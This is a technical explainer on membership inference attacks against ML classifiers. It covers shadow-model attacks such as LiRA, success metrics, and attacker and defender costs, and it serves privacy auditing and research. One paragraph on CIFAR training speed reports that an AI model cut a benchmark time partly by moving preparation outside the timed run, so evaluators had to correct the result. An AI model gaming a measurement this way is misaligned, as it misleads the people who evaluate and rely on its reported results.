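# Membership inference attacks: what they cost attackers and what defence costs model owners

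## Membership inference and how its costs are counted

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record, such as a photograph or a row of test results, and can use the model, called the target model. Records in the target model's training data are called members, and all other records are called non-members.

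For many training sets this information is useless. Nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a picture of a truck was used to train an image classifier. Membership becomes sensitive when everyone in the training set shares something private. Suppose a clinic that treats only HIV patients trains a model on their records to predict the right dose of a drug, and lets other doctors use it. Anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns that the neighbour has HIV. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave an example of this kind when they introduced the attack to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Geneticists had already worked out in the late 2000s how to tell from published statistics whether a person's genome was in a pool of DNA.

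Shokri and colleagues also limited membership inference to what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. If a model has learned that a symptom goes with a disease, anyone can apply that knowledge to every person with the symptom, whether or not the person's record was in the training set. No useful model can avoid this, and Shokri and colleagues did not count it as a leak.

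Model owners and outside evaluators run the same attacks as audits, to measure leakage. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes this as by far the most common way to audit a model's privacy. The resources an attack requires therefore matter to defenders as well.

### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger, who stands in for the model's owner, and an attacker. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, set it out in three steps:

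1. The challenger draws a training set from some population, trains the target model on it and lets the attacker query the model.
2. The challenger takes some records from the training set, mixes them with fresh records from the same population and hands the mixture to the attacker.
3. The attacker names the records that it believes to be members.

Older versions of the membership inference test give the attacker a single record, and a coin flip determines whether it is a member. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) used such a version in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* and showed why non-member records must come from the same population as members. When they do, the record alone gives no hint of whether it is a member, so any success beyond guessing must come from access to the model.

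The usual assumption is black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs and read the outputs, typically a probability for each possible class, but cannot see the model's internal parameters. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that attacks that use the parameters sometimes outperform black-box attacks, but only marginally.

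Many attackers also need more records from the population to train shadow models, which imitate the target but have training data the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker may train shadow models after step 2, once they have the candidate records, while a non-adaptive attacker must finish all training before then.

### Why models leak

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of error, on the training records. For a classifier, the loss on a record is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Training therefore directly raises the model's confidence in the correct class for members, but raises it for other records only as far as the learned patterns apply to them. The simplest attack, proposed by Yeom and colleagues, flags as a member every record whose loss is below some threshold.

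Overfitting widens the difference between a model's outputs on training records and on new ones. Yeom and colleagues define overfitting through the generalisation error, which is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records. In early experiments, Shokri and colleagues attacked models that Google's prediction service had trained on shopping records, all of which classified their training records almost perfectly. A model that sorted shoppers into 2 classes was also 98.4% accurate on new records, and only 50.5% of the records that the attack flagged as members were members, where guessing would give 50%. With 100 classes, accuracy on new records fell to 65.9% and the share of correct flags rose to 93.5%. The number of classes changed along with the accuracy gap, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of overfitting. Yeom and colleagues derived the attacker's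 advantage over guessing from the generalisation error, and in some cases the two are directly proportional.

Accuracy can understate how differently a model treats its training data and new data. Jebreel and Sánchez trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. It correctly labelled 99.94% of its training pictures and 93.63% of new ones, which suggests mild overfitting, but its average loss was 71 times as high on the new pictures (0.2272, against 0.0032 on the training pictures). Jebreel and Sánchez call the quotient of the two losses the loss ratio. These losses correspond to a confidence in the right answer of about 99.7% for training pictures and about 80% for new ones. An attacker can use that difference even when the model labels both pictures correctly.

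Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for an attack but not necessary, because a malicious training algorithm can produce a model that generalises well and still reveals which records it was trained on. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the vulnerability of ordinary models either. Carlini and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 models were 100 times as vulnerable as others with the same gap between training and test accuracy. They also found that vulnerability varies between records. Mislabelled pictures that they added to a training set were much easier to detect than typical ones, since a model is unlikely to be confident in a wrong label unless it has seen that label in training.

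### Measuring an attack's success

Most attacks compute a score for each record and flag the records above a threshold as members. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve. The area under that curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

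Early papers mostly reported the AUC, or the attack's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues objected that privacy should not be measured as an average. They compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. The two attacks are equally accurate, but only the first is a real threat to any user's privacy.

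The simple loss attack shows how overall accuracy can hide a failure to identify members. Carlini and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 60% against a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. Yet only 48% of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, were members. The attack's accuracy came from the other end of the scale, where the 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members.

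The AUC is misleading in the same way. On their own CIFAR-10 model, Jebreel and Sánchez compared an attack that uses a single threshold for all records with the non-adaptive form of the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), a leading shadow-model attack. The single-threshold attack had the higher AUC, 0.60 against 0.56. But at an FPR of 0.1%, it identified 0.097% of members, no better than guessing, while LiRA identified 3.3%.

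For this reason researchers now judge attacks by their TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less. Random flagging gives a TPR equal to the FPR, so an attack that finds only 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1% still does 50 times better than chance.

### Precision and the membership prior

Neither rate tells an attacker how far to trust a single flag. That is the job of precision, the share of flagged records that really are members. It depends on the membership prior *p*, the share of candidate records that are members before anyone runs an attack:

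precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

An attack with a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.1%, run on 10,000 candidates of whom 10% are members, flags 10 of the 1,000 members and 9 of the 9,000 non-members. Its precision is 10/19, or about 53%, so nearly half of its flags are wrong. The same attack's precision rises to 91% if half the candidates are members, and drops to 9% if only 1% are. With 10% members, cutting the FPR to 0.001% while holding the TPR at 1% would raise precision to 99%, which is why attackers care so much about very low false positive rates.

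The realistic prior depends on the attack scenario. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that the usual 50% is far too high for most cases where exposure would cause harm. Their example is an epidemic, with a hospital's patients as the members and the rest of the city as the non-members. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) gives a counterexample. If an attacker knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies but not which one, a prior near 50% is reasonable. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, choose 10% and call an attack reliable only if its precision reaches 95%. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report TPR and FPR because the prior is often unknown.

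A real attacker, working from outside, also cannot set the FPR exactly. Jebreel and Sánchez chose the attack threshold using only shadow models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. The actual FPR averaged 0.033% against CIFAR-10 models trained with standard measures against overfitting. Precision averaged 91% with a prior of 10% and 67% with a prior of 1%, and it varied widely between targets.

### What each side pays

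Attacker and defender pay in different currencies and at different times.

| Cost | Who pays | Measured in | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | Attacker | Target training runs | Once, or for every batch of records if the attack is adaptive |
| Data resembling the target's | Attacker | Records | Mostly once |
| Queries | Attacker | Queries per record | With every record |
| Knowledge of the training recipe | Attacker | Known, guessed or unknown | Whenever the recipe changes |
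| Training time | Defender | Target training runs | With every release |
| Serving time | Defender | Multiple of the undefended response time | With every query |
| Accuracy | Defender | Percentage points | As long as the model is in use |
| Auditing | Defender | Target training runs | With every release that the owner checks |

Training shadow models usually takes most of the attacker's computing time. *SMI* (2026), a paper on auditing models after some training data has been removed, reports timings for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. Training one shadow model took about 41 minutes, and one inference pass took about 45 seconds. Data and queries can partly replace each other. Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker without suitable records can search for synthetic ones by querying the target until it responds with high confidence. Each synthetic record took 156 queries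 on average, so a set of 30,000 would take about 4.7 million. Knowledge of the training recipe, meaning the model's architecture and how its owner trained it, has no natural price, and an attacker without it has to guess.

Jebreel and colleagues grade attacks by the number of extra models, the complexity of the final decision rule and the number of queries. An attack can count as cheap if it needs no extra model, but one extra model makes it moderate, and two or more make it expensive. The scale is easy to apply but coarse, because an attack with 2 shadow models is in the same class as one with 256.

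A finer unit is the target training run, which is the compute needed to train the undefended target model once. An attack with 256 shadow models of the target's size and type takes about 256 runs. Hours are a poor substitute because they depend on the hardware and the network. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, or about 26 hours for 256 models. Du and colleagues, using a different network, report 142 hours for LiRA with the same number of shadow models on the same images. Both attacks take the same number of target training runs. Because the unit measures compute relative to the target, it doesn't show whether an attack is practical. On the same hardware, 256 runs would take about a day if each lasted six minutes, but 21 years if each lasted a month.

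How often an attacker must repeat a computation can matter as much as how long it takes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Du and colleagues spent 14.22 hours preparing the non-adaptive form of LiRA and 0.08 hours judging the records. The attacker prepares once and can then judge any number of later records. The same preparation can also serve several target models, provided that they were trained by the same recipe on data from the same population. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models and used each in turn as the target, with the others as its shadow models. An adaptive attacker must train new shadow models for each new batch of records, though one set can serve the whole batch.

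The defender's training costs, by contrast, recur each time the owner trains a new version. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) reports them as a multiple of the undefended training cost, the same unit used for the attacker's costs, and lists the slowdown in serving separately. A defence that only alters the outputs may need no retraining, but it can slow down every response.

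Lost accuracy can't be converted into training runs, so it has to be counted separately. Some defences even raise accuracy. In the experiments in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025), early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its data too closely, had the shortest running time of the defences and raised test accuracy from 87.54% to 89.58%. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the distribution of trained models, gave the strongest protection in that comparison, but it took longer to run and significantly reduced accuracy.

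A model owner who audits with a shadow-model attack already has the data and the training procedure, but still has to train the shadow models, which is the attacker's largest expense. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) identifies this retraining as the main obstacle to routine large-scale audits.

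## How a shadow-model attack works and what it costs to run

A target model's confidence in a record doesn't show on its own whether the model trained on that record. If the model classifies a picture as a ship with 99% confidence, the picture may have been in its training data, or the ship may be so easy to recognise that any competent classifier would give the same confidence. The attacker therefore compares the target's confidence with that of shadow models, whose training data the attacker knows.

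### The original attack

Shokri and colleagues invented shadow training. Their attacker gathers data resembling the target model's training data and trains several shadow models on samples of it. Where possible, the shadow models use the target's architecture and training algorithm. If the target comes from a commercial training service that hides these details, the attacker can train the shadow models on the same service.

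The attacker then queries each shadow model with the records that model was trained on, labelling the outputs "in", and with an equal number of records it was not trained on, labelling those outputs "out". The attacker trains an attack classifier on these labelled outputs to tell "in" from "out", then applies it to the target's output on the candidate record. Because outputs differ by class, Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack classifier for each class the target can predict.

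The attack classifiers were tiny networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, so nearly all the computation went into training the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues trained 10 of them to attack a model of Texas hospital stays, 20 for shopping records, 50 for MNIST, 60 for location check-ins and 100 for the CIFAR pictures. The attack therefore took as much computation as training the target model 10 to 100 times. The hospital model predicted which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. In tests where half the candidate records were members of the training set, more than 85% of the records the attack flagged as members were members, for over 20 of those procedures.

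The method does much worse at low false positive rates. Carlini and colleagues reran it against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 256 shadow models, some of whose training data overlapped with the target's, which slightly strengthens the attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 0.3% of members. Its overall accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 59.4% for a plain loss threshold, which needs no shadow models. LiRA used the same number of shadow models and found 8.4% of members at the same false positive rate, an improvement that came entirely from how the attacker used the outputs.

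### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

Shokri's attack classifier applies the same standard to every picture of a dog. Carlini and colleagues showed why that fails by training 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recording each model's loss on individual pictures. Pictures differed in how high their loss was in models that hadn't trained on them, and also in how closely models could fit them when they were in the training set. These two properties varied separately, so a loss that would be strong evidence of membership for one picture could be unremarkable for another.

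LiRA therefore builds a separate test for every candidate record. In its adaptive form the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker pools the candidates with any other data from the same population and draws *N* random subsets, arranged so that each record falls in exactly half of them.
2. The attacker trains one shadow model on each subset, using the target's training recipe as far as possible.
3. For each candidate, the attacker queries all *N* shadow models and converts each model's confidence in the correct class to log-odds.
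4. The attacker fits one normal distribution (a Gaussian, or bell curve) to the *N*/2 values from models trained with the record, and another to the *N*/2 values from models trained without it.
5. The attacker queries the target, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.
6. The attacker flags the record as a member if this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold.

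LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, thresholding that ratio gives the highest true positive rate of any test with the same false positive rate. The lemma would apply exactly if the attacker knew how probable the target model was under each hypothesis. Nobody can calculate that for a neural network, so Carlini and colleagues used only the model's confidence on the candidate and estimated its distribution under each hypothesis from shadow models. Because of this approximation, LiRA is not guaranteed to be optimal.

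Log-odds make the bell curves a reasonable fit. Raw confidences pile up just below 1, and no normal distribution has that shape. The conversion is

φ(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

with the natural logarithm. A confidence of 50% becomes 0, 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9, so differences near certainty spread out instead of vanishing. The arithmetic needs some care, because a computer may round a very high confidence to exactly 1. Carlini and colleagues got better results by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong classes than by subtracting *p* from 1. That version only works if the target returns its full list of class probabilities.

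Fitting bell curves also reduces the number of shadow models an attacker needs. Without the curves, an attacker could count how many shadow models trained without the record are as confident as the target. But with 256 such models, the smallest share above zero is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%, which is too coarse for an FPR of 0.1%. A fitted curve extends past the observed values, which let Carlini and colleagues match a counting attack using 400 times fewer models. However, the attacker must assume a shape for the far tail of the distribution, where there are the fewest values to check it against.

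LiRA has remained a leading attack since 2021. Jebreel and Sánchez write that it is widely regarded as the best black-box attack at extremely low false positive rates. Some later papers, including *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as the score, which doesn't change the ranking of the records.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has 256 shadow models, half of them trained on a certain photograph of a dog. The 128 models trained without the photograph have average log-odds of 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 88%. The 128 trained with it average 5, or 99.3%. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The target model's confidence is 98.9%, or 4.5 in log-odds.

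That value lies 2.5 standard deviations above the "without" average, where the bell curve has a height of 0.0175, and half a standard deviation below the "with" average, where the height is 0.352. The likelihood ratio is 0.352 / 0.0175, or about 20, so the target's confidence is about 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training set as if it was not.

Whether a ratio of 20 is enough depends on the membership prior. If half the candidates are members, the photograph has a 95% chance of being one. If 10% are members, the chance is 69%. An attacker who wants few false alarms might set the threshold at 100, and would then flag this photograph only if the target's confidence exceeded 99.4%. About half of the models trained with the photograph would reach that confidence, but only about 0.1% of those trained without it would.

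For an easy photograph, models average 4.5 without training on it and 5 with it. The same target confidence of 98.9% then gives a ratio of 0.88, which is very slight evidence against membership. A loss threshold would treat the two photographs identically.

### Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks

The steps above only work for an adaptive attacker, since half the shadow models must train on each candidate. Carlini and colleagues call this the online attack. They also describe an offline version, whose shadow models never train on the candidates.

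*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) renames the online and offline versions adaptive and non-adaptive. The older names were confusing because the "offline" attacker can answer questions as they arrive, which is what computer scientists normally call online. According to the paper, the adaptive attack suits an attacker who is willing to use a lot of computation on particular records or who already holds the pool from which the owner drew the training set. It also suits an auditor looking for the worst case. The non-adaptive attack suits someone who receives a stream of questions and can't practically retrain for each one.

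A non-adaptive attacker has only the "without" curve, so they can't compute a likelihood ratio. Instead, they use the probability that a model trained without the record would be less confident than the target. For the dog photograph, such a model is more confident than the target 0.6% of the time, so the score is 0.994.

This one-sided test ignores how the model behaves when it has trained on the record. A third photograph might have the same "without" curve as the dog but be so hard to fit that training on it raises the average only from 2 to 2.5. A target value of 4.5 would then be unlikely whether or not the model had trained on the photograph, and the likelihood ratio would be only 3. The non-adaptive score would still be 0.994, because it depends only on the "without" curve. A non-adaptive attacker therefore can't tell strong evidence of membership from weak evidence when two records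 look equally unusual for non-members.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part contributes to both versions of LiRA. The figures are the share of CIFAR-10 members found at an FPR of 0.1%, and each row adds one part to the row above.

| Attack | Adaptive | Non-adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate threshold for each record | 1.7% | 1.3% |
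| Log-odds instead of loss | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Fitted bell curves | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Several queries per record | 8.4% | 7.1% |

Everything below the first row requires shadow models. The last row reflects augmentation, a common training technique in which the owner also trains on mirrored or slightly shifted copies of each picture. If the target model learned from those copies, its confidence on them is also evidence of membership.

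In these experiments, the non-adaptive attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% lower than that of the adaptive attack with the same number of shadow models. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, by Du and colleagues, reports a far larger drop. At the same FPR, switching from adaptive to non-adaptive LiRA reduced TPR from 2.60% to 0.94% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.03% to 2.71% on CIFAR-100.

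Apart from the missing curve, the two comparisons also differ in the attacker's training data. Du and colleagues let the adaptive attacker train on the pool that contained the target's training set, and gave the non-adaptive attacker separate pictures. This may account for part of the drop, although Carlini and colleagues saw no loss when they moved their shadow models to separate data from the same source. An outside attacker rarely has the owner's pool, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to what such an attacker can expect.

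An adaptive attacker can also train shadow models over several rounds. Ordinary LiRA judges each candidate record separately, but once the target's outputs are known, learning that one record is a member changes the odds for others. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* uses this by running the attack, treating the most confident verdicts as settled, and training new shadow models that reflect them before judging the rest. Nine rounds with LiRA on CIFAR-10 took 1,281 hours, roughly nine times the computation of one round, and nearly doubled the share of members found with no false positives, from 1.30% to 2.53%.

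### The cost of one attack

For *R* candidates and *m* queries per candidate, LiRA's cost is

cost = *N* × (training one shadow model) + (*N* + 1) × *R* × *m* × (one query)

The first term is equivalent to training the target *N* times if the shadow models match it in size and training. In the second term, only *R* × *m* queries go to the target, and its owner may charge for them. The rest run on the attacker's own shadow models.

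A few extra queries per picture strengthen the attack. Carlini and colleagues identified 5.6% of CIFAR-10 members with one query per picture and 7.5% when they also queried its mirror image. Querying 18 mirrored and shifted copies raised the share to 8.4%, but using all 162 possible copies gave no further gain.

Du and colleagues timed complete attacks on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The table gives their totals for adaptive LiRA with 256 shadow models, along with the time per model and rental cost calculated from them. The median on-demand price of an A100 was $1.94 an hour in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks posted prices across dozens of providers.

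| Dataset | Total time | Time per shadow model | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 2.9 hours | 41 seconds | $6 |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 3.4 hours | 48 seconds | $7 |
| MNIST | 14.4 hours | 3.4 minutes | $28 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) | 14.6 hours | 3.4 minutes | $28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 142.4 hours | 33 minutes | $276 |
| CIFAR-100 | 287.9 hours | 67 minutes | $558 |

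Training took all but 0.14 of the 14.40 hours on MNIST, much as in the non-adaptive version. Du and colleagues give this breakdown only for MNIST, where they didn't use augmented copies. On CIFAR-10 they queried each picture 18 times, so querying must have taken a larger share of the time.

By a rough estimate, training the shadow models still accounts for about 90% of the computation, and querying them accounts for the rest. Each of the 256 models trained on 10,000 pictures for 100 epochs (complete passes through the training data), which makes 256 million picture presentations in total. Querying each model 18 times about each of 20,000 candidates adds 92 million queries. A presentation in training takes about three times as much computation as a query, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters. The 33 minutes per model therefore include a few minutes of querying.

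The CIFAR-10 attack takes six days on one GPU, and Du and colleagues consider this much computation infeasible for practical privacy audits. An attacker can finish sooner by training the shadow models in parallel, since none depends on another. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a machine with eight A100s at $11.80 an hour if reserved in advance. Eight GPUs would finish the attack in about 18 hours for about $210. That is a small sum for one attack, but a burden for an owner who repeats the audit with every release or a researcher comparing a dozen attacks on ten targets each.

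For a larger target the bill grows in proportion. If one target training run costs $10,000, LiRA costs $2.56 million.

### Spreading the cost over records and targets

These totals cover tests of many records at once. The CIFAR-10 experiment used the same 256 shadow models to test about 20,000 candidate records, since each model had trained on a random half of them. Each record therefore took 26 seconds of GPU time and cost 1.4 cents. An adaptive attacker interested in a single person would need just as many shadow models and would pay the full $276.

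The non-adaptive version needs no retraining, so its savings grow with each new batch of candidates. With 100 separate batches of CIFAR-10 candidates, an adaptive attacker would train 25,600 shadow models at a cost of about $27,600. A non-adaptive attacker would train 256 for about $276 and then pay only for queries. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much power the attack loses, and the two sets of measurements above conflict on that point.

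Reusing the shadow models against ten targets with the same recipe and population would reduce the training runs per target from 256 to 25.6. LiRA allows this because its shadow models are trained without the target's outputs. Such reuse is most plausible when the recipe is public. Carlini and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that another developer had released, using that developer's training code for the shadow models. The released classifiers had trained on 50,000 of the dataset's 60,000 pictures, so each shadow model also trained on a random 50,000. On average, 213 shadow models had trained on a given picture and only 43 had not. Despite this imbalance, the attack identified about 5% of the members of one common network, a ResNet-34, at an FPR of 0.1%.

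When the target's training recipe changes, an attacker can no longer reuse the old shadow models unless they still resemble the new target closely enough. Some attacks that take less compute don't allow reuse at all. Du and colleagues propose an imitative attack that trains its models to copy one target's outputs, which cuts the CIFAR-10 attack to about seven hours but ties those models to that target.

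### How much the implementation matters

The hours and dollars above hold only for the implementation that Du and colleagues timed. They found that a CIFAR-100 model took twice as long as a CIFAR-10 model, although both used the same type of network and were trained on 10,000 pictures of the same size. The extra classes alone would hardly explain the difference.

Carlini and colleagues needed only six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, but that is long by the standards of people who compete to train such classifiers quickly, usually to 94% accuracy on the test pictures. The last winner of DAWNBench, a Stanford competition that ended in 2020, took 10 seconds on eight older GPUs, equivalent to about 32 seconds on one A100. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports reaching 94% in 3.29 seconds, 95% in 10.4 seconds and 96% in 46.3 seconds.

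The record has since fallen below two seconds. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, an evaluation of AI models as researchers, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the best time on one A100 from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. It did so by training on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then 28 by 28, before using the full 32 by 32. The evaluators had to correct the timing because the model had also moved some preparation outside the timed part of the run.

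At 1.828 seconds each, 256 models would take less than eight minutes to train and cost about 25 cents. Du and colleagues needed 142 hours, about 1,100 times as long. The amount of data explains little of the difference. The record program makes about nine passes over 50,000 pictures, so it processes 450,000 pictures per model, counting repeats, compared with a million in the slower experiment. Most of the gain must come from a network that needs less computation and software that keeps the GPU busy.

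If the owner trained the target with the same fast program, the fast shadow models match the target's training exactly, and the attack still requires 256 target training runs, though each takes very little compute. If the owner used a slow recipe and the attacker substitutes fast models to save money, similar test accuracy isn't enough to make them a fair stand-in, because LiRA depends on how confidence changes when a record joins the training set. A model trained on each picture nine times has had less opportunity to memorise it than one trained on it 100 times, so the attacker's "with" curves would probably sit too low. Speed contests also let competitors average a model's predictions over several altered copies of each test picture. Without that averaging, the 3.29-second program reaches 93.2% accuracy.

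Before relying on fast shadow models, an attacker could train a practice target with the slow recipe on known data and measure the TPR and FPR that the fast models achieve against it. If the slow recipe takes 33 minutes, training all 256 fast models would take about a quarter as long as one target training run, and training the practice target would add one full run.

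## How many shadow models are needed, and how closely they must match the target

An attacker can save money on LiRA by training fewer shadow models or spending less on each one. Training 16 shadow models instead of 256 would cut the cost of the CIFAR-10 attack to a sixteenth, from $276 to about $17. Either saving makes the attacker's estimate of the target's behaviour less accurate, as does a shortage of suitable data.

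### Why a few models give poor estimates

LiRA fits two bell curves to every candidate record. With *N* shadow models, the attacker estimates each curve's mean and standard deviation from only *k* = *N*/2 values. If the true standard deviation is *s*, the estimated mean is typically off by *s*/√*k*, and the estimated standard deviation by about *s*/√(2(*k* − 1)).

These errors matter most in the tail of the curve. On a normal distribution, 0.1% of values lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so an attacker who wants a false positive rate of 0.1% would put the threshold there. If the estimated standard deviation is too small, the threshold is too low by 3.09 times the error. The table shows the false positive rate for a single record when one of the two estimates is too low by its typical error.

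| Shadow models | Values per curve | FPR if the mean is too low | FPR if the standard deviation is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.48% | 3.4% |
| 16 | 8 | 0.31% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 32 | 0.18% | 0.35% |
| 256 | 128 | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.12% | 0.14% |

With 16 shadow models, a typical error in the mean triples the false positives, while a typical error in the standard deviation multiplies them by 12. Overestimates of the standard deviation don't offset underestimates, because they can remove at most the 0.1% false-positive rate the attacker planned for, while underestimates can add many times that. Records whose standard deviation is underestimated also get extreme likelihood ratios, so they cluster at the top of the ranking, where the attacker looks for members.

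The remedy is to keep a separate mean for each record but use one variance for all of them. With 16 models and 20,000 candidates, the attacker can pool 160,000 values for the "with" curves and as many for the "without" curves, which almost eliminates random error in the variance. But records differ in spread, so the shared variance is somewhat wrong for most of them, however many models the attacker trains.

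### What more models buy

LiRA's developers compared using one shared variance for all examples with estimating a separate variance for each, on CIFAR-10. With fewer than 64 shadow models, the shared variance found more members at an FPR of 0.1%. With more than 64, separate variances did slightly better, finding 8.4% of members against 7.9% with 1,024 models. The shared version came close to the best result with as few as 16 models. Training 1,024 models brought no visible improvement over 256, which also found 8.4%.

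Extra models seem to help more on MNIST. Du and colleagues tested several attacks with computing budgets equivalent to 1 to 256 shadow models, and adaptive LiRA improved substantially with 256. They object to the common practice of comparing new attacks against LiRA with only 64 or 128 models, because this makes the new attacks look better than they are.

The two results may differ because membership has a smaller effect on MNIST models. Du and colleagues measured the average distance between shadow models' "with" and "without" distributions and got 0.01 on MNIST, 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on CIFAR-100. The closer the two distributions are, the more precisely an attacker has to estimate them to tell which one a value came from. Results on MNIST also vary a lot between targets. Over ten target models, non-adaptive LiRA with 256 shadow models found an average of 0.34% of members at an FPR of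 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. A test on a single target could therefore easily miss a modest gain from extra shadow models or show one that isn't there.

Du and colleagues saw a similar crossover in their imitative attack. Its standard version scores a record by how far the target's output lies from the "with" and "without" means, which amounts to a likelihood ratio with a fixed variance. This scoring worked better than fitting bell curves when computation was scarce and worse when it was plentiful.

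The value of extra models also depends on how many false positives the attacker can accept. Difficulty calibration, an older attack, adjusts the target's loss on a record using the shadow models' loss, but doesn't estimate a spread. On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues ran it with 10 shadow models and LiRA with 256. In the non-adaptive setting, calibration found 3.01% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 2.71% for LiRA, but at an FPR of 0.001% it found 0.18%, compared with LiRA's 0.36%. When the attacker could train shadow models on the candidate records, LiRA found more than twice as many members as calibration at an FPR of 0.1%. The attacks differ in more than the number of models, but the pattern fits the arithmetic above, since a good estimate of the spread matters most far out in the tail.

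Attacks that count shadow models instead of fitting bell curves need even more of them at low false positive rates. Attack-R, a counting attack published in 2022, used 999 shadow models for one set of shopping records. For a larger CIFAR-10 network, its developers could train no more than 29, and with so few models Attack-R and LiRA found similar shares of members at low false positive rates. Du and colleagues ran Attack-R with 256 models, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1% by counting, and it found no members at that rate on any of four image datasets.

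### Records that need only a few models

All these figures are averages over records, and some records are far easier to attack than others. Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023), in *Why Train More?*, explain the difference by memorisation. They use a score that compares how often models label a record correctly when they have trained on it and when they haven't:

memorisation = P(correct label | trained with the record) − P(correct label | trained without it)

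A typical picture of a ship scores near 0 because models classify it correctly whether or not they were trained on it, while a picture of a ship mislabelled as a frog can score near 1.

A record with a high memorisation score is easy to attack. An attacker can flag it as a member whenever the target predicts the record's label. This attack's TPR minus its FPR equals the memorisation score, so the best possible attack must do at least as well. If the score is 1, the attack determines membership without error from a single query.

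Choi and colleagues argue that the number of shadow models an attacker needs is proportional to 1 divided by the memorisation score. They start from a standard result that the number of observations needed to tell two distributions apart depends on the squared Hellinger distance between them. That distance can't exceed the memorisation score, so a low score means the attacker needs many observations.

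This is only a rough guide to the number of shadow models. The inequality proves that the attacker needs at least about 1/score observations, but it doesn't rule out needing more. The standard result also assumes that the attacker already knows the two distributions, whereas a real attacker trains shadow models to learn them. The score also ignores confidence. In the earlier example of the dog photograph, models trained without the picture were 88% confident in the right label and models trained with it were 99.3% confident. Nearly all the models label the picture correctly, so its memorisation score would be close to 0. But the two bell curves lie three standard deviations apart, so an attacker could detect the gap with only a handful of models.

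The experiments support the main claim for strongly memorised records. Choi and colleagues added small numbers of unusual pictures to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained 2,000 shadow models for each mixture. One mixture combined MNIST's handwritten digits with 1,000 photographs of house numbers. The table gives LiRA's results with all 2,000 models.

| Records attacked | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
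| All records in the mixture | 0.53 | 2.15% |
| Randomly chosen house numbers | 0.95 | 51.5% |
| Strongly memorised house numbers | 1.0 | 100% |

For strongly memorised records, 5 shadow models did as well as 2,000. In one case, one model trained with the records and one trained without them were enough for an AUC of 1.0. For unusual pictures chosen at random, fewer than 50 models matched the AUC of 2,000, but this is weak evidence of how they compare at very low false positive rates, where AUC is a poor guide. For ordinary digits, even 2,000 models gave an AUC barely above guessing, because most digits leave almost no trace that an attack could detect.

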